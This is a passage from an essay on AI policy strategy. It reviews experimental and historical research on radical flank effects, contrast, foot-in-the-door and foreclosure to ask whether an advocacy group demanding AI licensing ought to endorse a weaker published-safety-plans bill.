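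These experiments tested favours between strangers, often students, whereas a senator has many other reasons for a vote. But if the technique works in politics, it should work for a group that asks for licences, is refused, and then offers to support published plans. A group that keeps insisting on licences hasn't conceded anything. If a moderate group then asks for published plans, this looks more like the experiment with two requesters, in which the large request did harm. Researchers have also studied a small request followed by a larger one (foot-in-the-door), which is more relevant to whether weak laws lead to strong ones.

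### When the strong demand itself gains support

A strong demand can also persuade people to support it, which is closer to what Overton had in mind. *Media platforming and the normalisation of extreme right views* (2025) reports survey experiments in Britain and Australia that used real Sky News interviews with extreme-right activists. People who saw uncritical interviews agreed more with the activists' statements and thought that more of the public agreed.

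The second result may matter as much as the first, because people hide opinions that they think others reject. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin argue in *From Extreme to Mainstream* that an election can quickly change which opinions are socially acceptable by showing people what those around them privately think. If many legislators privately favour licences but each believes the others don't, a public campaign could reveal that support, but it would fail if the support doesn't exist. Any gain would go directly to licences, and published plans might even look inadequate by comparison.

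### How strong demands backfire

The person making an extreme demand may lose credibility. In *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences*, 2,006 people in the United States and 1,999 in Israel evaluated candidates whose characteristics the researchers varied. Candidates lost support if they proposed radical solutions or had a rigid, dogmatic style. The average penalty for extremity was 16 percentage points, and respondents punished extreme candidates from their own party as well as from the other side.

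Another experiment suggests a smaller penalty. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter on polling, reports that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that candidates who moved to the "elite middle" on the issues gained only one to two points in vote margin. The experiment gave every voter full information, so the newsletter puts the likely gain in a real campaign at half that or less. Moving to the middle differs from dropping a radical proposal, which may explain much of the gap between the two results. *Voting under Salience Bias and Strategic Extremism* (Bilgin and Destan, 2024) presents a theoretical model of voters with limited attention, in which politicians may strategically take extreme positions even when all the voters are moderate.

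The harm from taking an extreme position may also depend on who takes it. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025) argue in *Discounting extreme positions* that a far-right party is hurt less by its extreme positions once others treat it as normal, because moderate voters stop believing it means them. By analogy, a respected campaign group might demand licences with little harm to its reputation, partly because legislators assume it will settle for less. But that assumption would also weaken any threat to withhold endorsement.

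All these studies concern the party or candidate taking the position. A campaign group isn't running for office and may be willing to be disliked. The greater danger for the weaker measure is that opponents use the strong demand against everyone on the group's side.

Critics most often cite the American slogan "defund the police." In 2020, some of its defenders expected that the slogan, and the stronger call to abolish the police, would make other reforms easier to accept. Republicans instead linked the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it. Slow Boring argues that police reform became a subject Democratic leaders wanted to avoid. I don't think the case settles whether strong demands help weaker ones, since murders also rose sharply in 2020 and most bills need sixty votes in the Senate, but it shows that a movement can't control who uses its slogans.

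<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: "I don't think the case settles the matter, since" should read "The case doesn't settle the matter, since". -->

Extreme demands can also mobilise opponents. The same essay attributes record support for immigration at the start of Biden's presidency to Donald Trump's rhetoric, which had pushed Democrats and independents the other way. As a check, it suggests campaigners ask whether the other side's extremists have ever made its moderates more appealing to them.

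### The argument among AI policy advocates

In 2024 an AI policy writer complained in an online forum that AI safety advocates relied too much on the Overton window metaphor. The writer argued that it makes it easy to forget that a radical proposal can discredit its allies, because people rarely close a window by accident while trying to open it. The writer thought such damage was likely in Washington, where busy officials judge proposals quickly by who supports them and how credible they seem. In the writer's experience, effective lobbyists there look for small wins that are useful in themselves and leave less to ask for next time.

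Someone with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills and that those few tend to be very large. That favours big requests, although small provisions can also get into large bills. Another advocate had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None had complained of radical ideas, and the nearest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen. This advocate thought that people hurt their cause through ignorance, rudeness and vague requests, and that opponents of regulation would call almost any rule extreme. The policymakers' answers are informative but probably too reassuring, because people are polite to visitors and officials who thought the ideas absurd may never have agreed to meet.

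Both sides approved of public warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's after he left Google and the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The critic distinguished these from demands that governments take specific radical steps. The two sides disagreed about a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international ban on large AI training runs that countries would enforce by airstrikes on data centres if necessary. The critic had heard people in Washington cite "bombing datacenters" as proof that people worried about AI were unreasonable, but had also sometimes heard it used in ways that seemed to make milder ideas more acceptable.

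They also disagreed about how small measures add up. The critic cited reporting requirements for AI developers in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave officials experience and legal authority that later rules could extend. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so these gains were easier to reverse than the critic had hoped. The critic accepted that even a 2% chance at an adequate policy would be the better choice if there were no time to build on small wins. With five years available, the critic preferred to win something in 2024 and more in 2026.

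Neither side had much systematic evidence, and the critic asked for some. One respondent cited research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near the first number they hear. The finding is robust, but estimating a price or a quantity is very different from voting on a bill.

### Demanding more while signing

Nearly all of this argument concerns what advocates ask for, so an advocate who wants the benefits of contrast can still endorse the weaker measure. Legislators who hear the licensing group testify for licences will have licences in mind when they judge the bill. If the comparison makes the bill look moderate, it will do so even if the group has endorsed the bill.

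The door-in-the-face effect almost requires a group to sign in support of the weaker measure, because the smaller request has to come as a concession from whoever made the larger one. A group can also persuade people that licences are a good idea without refusing to sign, though praising published plans too warmly may undercut its case.

A refusal could still help by reassuring legislators who fear overregulation or by showing that the group is serious about licences. None of the experiments above varied whether a group endorsed the weaker option, so they don't show how large these extra effects are or whether they would make up for the lost endorsement.

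They give even less support to silence, because a legislator can't compare published plans with a demand that nobody has voiced.

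## Experiments on radical and moderate groups in one movement

The experiments on contrast asked people about policies, but voters and legislators often hear of a demand through the group that makes it. Researchers have therefore tested whether a radical group changes how the public sees a moderate group in the same movement. In most of these experiments, the radical group was radical only in its tactics, such as violence, vandalism or blockades. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied the radical group's demands and tactics separately.

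### Four versions of the same group

In the first of their two online experiments, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Its agenda was either moderate (better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating) or radical (an end to all use of animal products). Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Each person read one of the four combinations of agenda and tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated how radical it seemed, how much they identified with it and how much they supported it.

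The second experiment involved 1,656 people and focused on the climate movement. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group educated the public, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

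| Agenda and tactics of the other group | Support for the moderate animal group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

On average, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points out of 7 in the first experiment and by nearly 4 points out of 100 in the second. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). If half the public initially supported the moderates, a shift of that size would raise that support to about 56%. A radical agenda changed average support by less than 0.05 points in the first experiment and by 0.5 in the second, and chance could easily explain both changes.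 The radical agenda made people identify somewhat more with the moderate animal group, but not with the moderate climate group.

The moderates seem to have gained because their tactics looked milder beside stone-throwing, which made people identify with them more. Simpson and colleagues measured these perceptions but didn't vary them, so they can't be sure which came first. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way. It isn't clear that the cause gained along with the moderate group. In the animal experiment, radical tactics didn't change answers to broader questions, such as whether people would eat less meat. In the climate experiment, they didn't detectably reduce support for climate policies.

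### A radical agenda with ordinary tactics

The split between agenda and tactics is the most important result for anyone deciding whether to endorse a bill, because a group that refuses is often radical only in its demands. The licensing group, for example, belongs in the third row of the table. The moderates in that row did slightly better than those in the first row, by 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.8 out of 100. With roughly 280 people reading each version in one experiment and 410 in the other, differences that small could be due to chance. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a strong demand makes moderate groups more popular.

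Simpson and colleagues suspect that a group's actions influence outsiders more than its words do. Outsiders can see that a group has blocked a road, but they may treat its mission statement as public relations. If so, a refusal to sign might influence them more than a demand on a website, because it is an action. But a refusal is also far less vivid than a truck covered in blood, and most voters will never hear of it.

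The experiments don't rule out an effect of agendas, partly because the demands differed less than the tactics did. Participants rated the two climate agendas 26 points apart on a 100-point scale of radicalness, and the two sets of tactics 46 points apart. If the moderates' gain were proportional to the gap in radicalness, the radical agenda should have added about 2 points to their support. The measured gain was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so a 2-point effect remains possible.

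The moderate climate group also had no deadline for ending fossil fuels, so readers had nothing to compare directly with a deadline of one year or fifteen. The policy experiments that found a contrast effect presented comparable proposals side by side. Licences and published plans are also comparable, since both are rules for the same companies. A demand for licences might therefore make the published-plans bill look milder without making the groups that back the bill more popular.

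### Gains for moderates, losses for radicals

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) varied only tactics, so their results are more about violence than about refusals to endorse. But they added a version of the experiment in which both groups were violent, which let them measure how a moderate group affects a radical one.

In their British study, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about protests against a university that was cutting back on environmentally friendly catering. In the peaceful version, two groups held demonstrations and contacted students by email or petition. In the violent version, both groups harassed people, and a security guard was injured in one of their demonstrations. In the mixed version, the main group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. Support for the peaceful main group was 3.36 out of 7 in the peaceful version and 4.12 in the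 mixed one, a gain of half a standard deviation, although both versions described the group in the same words. The smaller violent group received slightly less support when the main group was peaceful than when it was also violent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The American study, which had 455 participants and used a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, showed the opposite pattern. The peaceful group gained only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant. The violent group lost about half a standard deviation; its support was 1.91 when it appeared beside a peaceful group and 2.70 when it appeared beside another violent one. Dasch and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that the American article, unlike the British one, told readers that the two groups had split from a single movement over tactics.

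The researchers also expected stronger effects among people who already sympathised with the cause. In the American study, sympathetic readers supported the peaceful group about half a point more when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic readers didn't change their view. However, the difference between these two reactions was not statistically significant. The evidence was a little firmer for the violent group, whose support fell more among sympathisers than among other readers when they could compare it with a peaceful group. Almost everyone in the British sample was sympathetic, so the idea couldn't be tested there. If the pattern is real, radical tactics mostly increase support for moderates among people who already agree with them, who are seldom the people whose votes a bill still needs.

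### Newer experiments disagree

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group (0.03 standard deviations). A sample that small could easily miss an effect of 0.14 but would probably detect one of 0.5. Kane suggests that the participants' politics, chance differences between the experimental groups or careless reading may explain the result.

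A much larger French experiment also found no benefit for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how a representative sample of 8,001 people reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. With so many participants, the experiment should have detected a gain for the moderate group as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

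A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that such null results are unusual and that radical groups usually either strengthen or weaken moderate ones. But researchers may also be less likely to publish null results.

How moderates respond to radicals may explain some of the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a moderate climate group either endorsed another group's actions or distanced itself from them. When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderates rose by about half a standard deviation if they distanced themselves, but hardly at all if they endorsed the tactics.

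This experiment is the closest to the question of endorsement, but it is still not a close match. It involved moderates choosing whether to endorse a protest, not radicals choosing whether to endorse a bill. If the result also holds for agendas, a group that backs published plans could gain by publicly disagreeing with the licensing group. That benefit would depend on allies criticising the licensing group, so the licensing group couldn't produce it by refusing to sign.

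Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. When the first public protests against catastrophic AI risks took place in 2023, there was no significant research on whether such protests work, according to *Go Mobilize*, a forum post on what AI campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops. There still seems to be no experiment that compares radical and moderate AI groups.

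### What it costs to be the radical group

The harm to the group that uses extreme tactics is better established than any benefit to its allies. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. People gave less support to movements that blocked highways, vandalised property or took other extreme action. Support fell even among natural sympathisers, according to *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). Feinberg and colleagues traced the loss to moral disapproval, which weakened people's emotional connection to the movement and made them identify with it less. They call this a dilemma because the same actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

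Researchers disagree about whether radical protest also reduces support for the cause. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) had about 1,700 people in Germany read a report of a climate protest outside the transport ministry. The activists stood in a park in one version and blocked the street in the others. Readers disapproved of the blockade, but their support for the activists' demands hardly changed. Nylund and colleagues found much the same with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The French experiment, which found lower support for climate policies, probably deserves more weight. It was several times larger, so it could detect a small loss that the others would miss, and its sample was representative, while Joly and colleagues recruited theirs through social media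 and an email list.

A group that only declines to sign a letter avoids losing support over extreme tactics, but it may still lose support over its agenda. In the animal-rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, a radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics, which cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. Ending all use of animal products would change most people's daily lives, and licensing a few AI companies would not, so a group demanding licensing should expect a smaller loss. Even so, a strong demand can make a group less popular without making its moderate allies more popular, which weakens the case for making one purely to help them. A group that wants the policy itself has a better reason to accept the loss of support.

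### From survey answers to votes

Participants in most of these experiments judged invented groups after reading about a page on them. Real groups have reputations, and their opponents try hard to link the moderates with the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that this could shrink the moderates' gain or turn it into a loss. They also note that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes contrast more likely. If weeks had passed, readers might have remembered that animal rights activists throw entrails but not which group did it.

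Evidence from German media suggests that the effects fade. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined news articles and readers' comments about Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, and the more moderate Fridays for Future. Soon after coverage of Last Generation, news articles and left-leaning comments were more favourable to Fridays for Future, while right-leaning comments were less favourable. The study found no lasting gain for Fridays for Future. This left-right split also conflicts with the American experiments, in which party affiliation made no difference.

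A small rise in the moderates' popularity might never reach legislators, but they may notice immediately when a group they rely on for advice refuses to sign.

None of these experiments includes a group that refuses to endorse a bill. A direct test would keep the licensing group's demand and tactics the same in every version, and vary only whether it endorsed the published-plans bill, stayed silent, set conditions or opposed it. Participants would then rate both the bill and licensing. Researchers would need about 800 people per version, or 3,200 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between any two versions. They could recruit that many voters, but they couldn't run a test of that size on California legislators, because there are only 120.

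## Records of real movements with a radical wing

Historical records cover the donors and officials that experiments leave out. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named the radical flank effect, used such records to study what happened to moderate Black organisations in the United States as other parts of the civil rights movement became more militant. He thought the militants had helped the moderates, although the common view was that militancy had provoked a white backlash that hurt the whole movement. He looked for evidence in the moderates' financial accounts.

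### Donations to the civil rights movement

Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, including donations and grants from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. Morgan (1990) reviewed the resulting book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. Haines placed the National Urban League and the NAACP at the moderate end, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s, but the income of CORE and SNCC fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

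As Morgan points out, 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Some groups, including CORE, wouldn't disclose their full accounts, although the moderates' records were more complete. The timing is a bigger problem, because the moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed. If sympathy for civil rights was growing generally, every group would have received more. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, who found that philanthropy for social movements had been growing since the early 1950s. The split after 1965 fits Haines's argument better, but donors who disliked the radicals' new direction may have taken their money elsewhere.

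These causes are hard to separate in the Ford Foundation's grants. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The Urban League received by far the most, a little over $4 million in 1970. As riots peaked in 1967 and Black Power activists made new demands, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates, which is the effect Haines described. But Ford also had a new president from 1966, who was much keener on civil rights than his predecessor. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had given Ford a law to help implement, and the foundation favoured long-established organisations in every field. It even gave CORE's Cleveland chapter $475,000 in 1967, partly in the hope of making a militant group more conventional.

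Donations can also change what a moderate group asks for. The Rockefeller Archive Center cites Megan Ming Francis, who found that between the 1920s and 1940s a funder shifted the NAACP's focus from lynching to education. A moderate group can therefore receive more money while the stronger demand gets less attention.

Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act and two major laws on poverty and education in 1964 and 1965. Haines also argued that in passing these laws, officials facing a racial crisis had met the moderates' long-standing demands rather than the radicals'. Malcolm X made a similar argument in Selma in 1965, saying that if white people saw the alternative, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King." But the Black Panthers, one of the groups Haines credited, formed in 1966, after all four laws had passed.

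In his draft speech for the 1963 March on Washington, SNCC's chairman, John Lewis, said the group could not wholeheartedly support President Kennedy's civil rights bill because it was too little and too late. Other march leaders persuaded him to change the text, and he told the crowd that SNCC supported the bill "with great reservations". Congress later strengthened the bill, notably by adding a ban on discrimination in employment. Moderate civil rights groups and labour unions had lobbied for that ban while supporting the bill, so the case supports endorsing a measure and asking for more at least as strongly as it supports refusing.

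In a study of the movement's organisations, *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo (2007) found that a wider range of goals led to more protests, while a wider range of tactics made the movement more likely to get the policy it wanted. This resembles the online experiments, in which tactics mattered more than demands. However, a movement can have a wide range of goals without having a radical agenda.

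### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the campaign for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They asked about Just Stop Oil, climate policies and Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

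People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. If there were no real link, chance would produce one this strong less than 1% of the time (p = 0.004 for support and 0.007 for identification). These p-values don't measure the size of the change. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, but the protests may not have caused that rise, because the United Nations held its annual climate conference in the same month.

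The link with awareness is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it comes from comparing people whose awareness grew with people whose awareness didn't. But people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. Someone who followed the news more closely that fortnight might have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for separate reasons. In *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, an online discussion of another Just Stop Oil survey, a researcher acknowledged that people who already care about the climate are more likely to hear of the group and may also be more willing to change their views in its favour. Comparing only people with the same initial level of concern would help, but the samples would be small.

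Just Stop Oil's protests probably reduced support for the group itself. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported on three surveys in which support for the group fell as more people heard of it, until only 18.1% supported its protests. Support for the climate policies it backed did not fall.

Mild protest may be enough to raise concern about the climate. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, found that concern rose in Germany after both climate strikes and civil disobedience. It is also uncertain how long such gains last, since the M25 surveys covered about two weeks and the German media study in the previous section found no lasting benefit for moderates.

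The M25 study is almost entirely about tactics. Just Stop Oil's main demand was that Britain license no new oil and gas projects, which many mainstream environmental groups also wanted. It differed from those groups in its tactics, which included climbing motorway gantries. The licensing group differs from more moderate groups mainly in what it demands.

### The fossil fuel divestment campaign

The divestment campaign is a closer match. The American writer Bill McKibben and his organisation, 350.org, urged universities, pension funds and other institutions to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. The demand was radical, but most of the campaigning was conventional. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then both at the University of Michigan, used news texts to trace how the campaign affected the American climate debate. Vox (2017) reported that they wanted to know whether McKibben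 had strengthened the moderates or discredited them by association.

The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* concludes that the divestment campaign's stated objective was largely impossible to achieve, but that the campaign widened the debate and made other progressive ideas more viable. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* quotes researcher Andrew Hoffman as saying that news coverage of divestment drew attention to "stranded assets", meaning fossil fuel reserves and equipment that could lose their value, and to policies such as cap-and-trade, in which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute.

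This is the best evidence from a real movement that a strong demand can help milder ones without disruption. But it shows only what journalists discussed, not what voters wanted or legislators passed. Congress has never enacted a national carbon tax or an economy-wide cap-and-trade system. Hoffman's claim that few journalists wrote about cap-and-trade before the campaign is also hard to accept, because cap-and-trade was the core of the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, several years earlier.

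We also can't observe how the debate over stranded assets would have developed without the divestment campaign. Financial analysts were warning about stranded assets before McKibben took up the idea, and the collapse in oil prices in 2014 gave business journalists a separate reason to write about it. The campaign may have amplified a debate that was already growing.

There also seems to have been a limit to how radical a demand could be and still work. A version of the article on Resilience adds that more radical movements, such as those that blamed capitalism for the lack of progress, had less influence on the debate. McKibben made a radical demand in the language of financial risk, which investors and business reporters already used. This suggests that the licensing group might help its allies more by comparing AI licences with the approvals required for new medicines than by attacking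 technology companies in general. Nothing in the divestment study suggests that the group would also have to reject a published-plans bill.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Studies of revolutions cover many more cases, but the radical groups in those cases used weapons. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) covers 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group active in the same country, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60%) without one.

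That difference could be due to chance. It was slightly larger when the armed group came from within the campaign; 41% of those campaigns succeeded. Campaigns with an armed group also attracted fewer participants, roughly 50,000 compared with 100,000 after adjusting for population, and bigger campaigns were more likely to win. Violence may therefore hurt a campaign by discouraging people from joining. Chenoweth and Schock caution that the cause could run the other way, since a campaign that fails to attract people may lead some members to take up arms.

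Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, seem to contradict this. They looked at nonviolent campaigns year by year from 1946 to 2006 and counted substantial concessions as well as complete victories. Campaigns made such gains in 46% of the years with repeated terrorist attacks by groups that shared their goals, and in 36% of the years without them. That difference could be due to chance. But after allowing for factors such as a campaign's size and the government's repression, they found that terrorism was associated with a much higher chance of concessions when the peaceful campaign had central leadership and a clear chain of command, and with little change when it didn't.

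One explanation for concessions to moderates is that a government which fears worse violence has a reason to make a deal with them, provided they can keep their supporters from joining the violent fringe. In Thailand, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections in February 2006 after bomb attacks and mass peaceful protests, and said that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to stir up violence. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil leaders were too weak to hold their movement together. The armed Tamil Tigers displaced them, and a decades-long civil war followed.

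The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they count different things. Suppose a campaign wins major concessions in each of two years and then collapses. Belgioioso and colleagues would count two gains, while Chenoweth and Schock would count one failure. Chenoweth and Schock also included armed groups whose aims were very different from the peaceful campaign's, such as the communist guerrillas in the Philippines in the 1980s, while Belgioioso and colleagues included only terrorists who shared the campaign's broad aims. When Belgioioso and colleagues used a general measure of violent groups, or looked at riots instead, they too found no clear effect.

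Neither result applies directly to a group that won't sign a letter. Chenoweth and Schock note that scholars also call groups radical for refusing to compromise. That meaning is the closest to withholding endorsement, but they deliberately studied only violence. All the campaigns they studied had sweeping goals, so their data can't be used to determine what happens when one group wants more than another.

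The reasoning about deals may still apply. A legislator might support published plans partly to settle the argument over AI safety, and moderate groups can offer that only if other campaigners will accept the result. If the licensing group refuses and promises to keep fighting, the bill won't settle the argument. The legislator may then offer more, or decide that the bill isn't worth the trouble.

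### When moderates gained

Haines and the divestment researchers each followed one movement over time, so they could have mistaken a general rise in sympathy or interest for an effect of the radicals. The M25 survey and the cross-national studies have comparison groups, but the groups may have differed from the start. The M25 survey provides the best evidence on public opinion, but none of these studies isolates the effect of a radical group on a law.

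Researchers have also tended to choose famous movements, often American ones, and broader samples offer less evidence that a radical wing helps. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945, in which less militant organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones with similar interests were also active. They also cite Omar Wasow's research on the 1960s and 1970s, which found that violent protests moved nearby voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent ones moved them towards the Democrats.

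Where moderates made gains, outsiders could usually tell them apart from the radicals. In the Texas women's movement, conflict between the factions let moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals and appeal to political elites. In the Philippines, the Catholic Church supported the peaceful movement against Ferdinand Marcos while criticising the communist guerrillas. In South Africa, by contrast, the African National Congress itself turned from civil disobedience to sabotage in the early 1960s, and the government crushed both.

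A refusal to endorse meets this condition easily, because legislators can see from it exactly where the licensing group and its moderate allies disagree. But moderates also tended to gain when someone powerful wanted an alternative to the radicals. Ford's staff were worried about Black Power, and American officials about a communist victory in the Philippines. Legislators have little reason to require published plans as an alternative to licensing unless they think licensing might happen. The group's refusal alone is unlikely to convince them of that, so the group would first need enough public or legislative support to make licensing a realistic prospect.

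## Does a weak measure build or drain support for a strong one?

Passing the published-plans bill could change how many people support licensing, an effect the two-period bargaining model doesn't include. Researchers have looked for lost support (foreclosure) mainly in surveys, and for gained support (stepping stones) mainly in the history of climate policy.

### An easy policy beside a hard one

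Six American experiments published in 2019 offer the most direct evidence of foreclosure. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a "nudge" in which electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, most participants decided on the two policies one after the other, in an order the researchers varied.

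| Participants | Support for the tax alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | 72% | 63% |
| 399 who read more about the tax's cost to consumers | 46% | 38% |
| 402 who also read about that cost | 45% | 26% |
| 409 who decided on one policy at a time | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, one policy at a time | 76% | 59% |
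| 379 online participants, one policy at a time | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell every time, although chance could explain the drops in the second, third and last rows. The average loss was 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points when support starts near half. Participants could choose both policies. A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax at 44%, so they weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Even the policy school's graduates showed the same effect, and more than half of them had held jobs that involved public policy.

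In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would do little because most emissions came from other sources. Of these people, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard only about the nudge first. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

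This is useful to the licensing group, because it can endorse published plans and tell legislators in the same letter how little those plans would do. Refusing to sign might make the point more forcefully, but, as with the compromise effect, legislators would still have the easy option.

### The feeling of having done enough

Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student, found a similar effect in Japan without offering anyone a second policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel asked around 12,000 people whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them first checked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign. The rest read either a description of the campaign or nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political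 Will for Bigger Actions*. People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, Stanford News reported in *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it before. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. He concluded that people who felt they had done enough didn't want the government to make them do more. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect, which might mean that a token law does less damage than one that looks substantial. Another result complicates that interpretation, because people who only ticked a box to say that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax.

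Later research suggests that the effect is less common than Werfel's result implies. *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only when, among other conditions, the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, in which a message about individual action did reduce support for climate policy in farming. Those owners may have expected to bear some of the cost.

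Werfel's effect is less likely for AI rules than for carbon taxes. Licensing would impose its direct costs on a few companies, so most voters have less reason to look for an excuse to avoid it. Published plans also require nothing of voters, so voters can't feel that they have already made a sacrifice. But legislators do the work of passing the first bill, and may well feel that they have done enough.

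### Foot in the door

If the foot-in-the-door technique, which means making a small request before a larger one, works in politics, a legislator who has voted for published plans should be easier to persuade about licences. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed several reasons why the technique might work. Two are that people who agree to the first request may start to see themselves as supporters of the cause, or may want to act consistently.

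A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for the foot-in-the-door technique, with some experiments showing the opposite effect. A year later, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found a correlation of only 0.17 between the technique and agreement, even under the best conditions, which is about as small as the door-in-the-face effect. The technique also worked only when the request served some social good. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no study has matched the size of the original effect. In its 2003 repeat of the original experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

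The newest estimate is more favourable. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations when both requests were for things like volunteering or giving to charity. They also tested the opposite idea, moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse later. Across 217 results from about 31,000 participants, a good deed reliably increased bad behaviour, such as cheating, in studies that measured it, but didn't reliably reduce later good behaviour. If voting for a safety law resembles doing a good deed at all, voting for a weak one probably doesn't make a legislator feel entitled to reject a strong one.

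Charity experiments that test whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one may not predict how legislators vote. A legislator often votes for a bill in return for something else, and *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that an incentive for the first request changed how well the technique worked. The usual explanation is that people who get something in return don't conclude that they care about the cause. Opponents will also lobby the legislator between the votes on the weak and strong measures, which doesn't happen in the charity experiments.

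### News of animal welfare reforms

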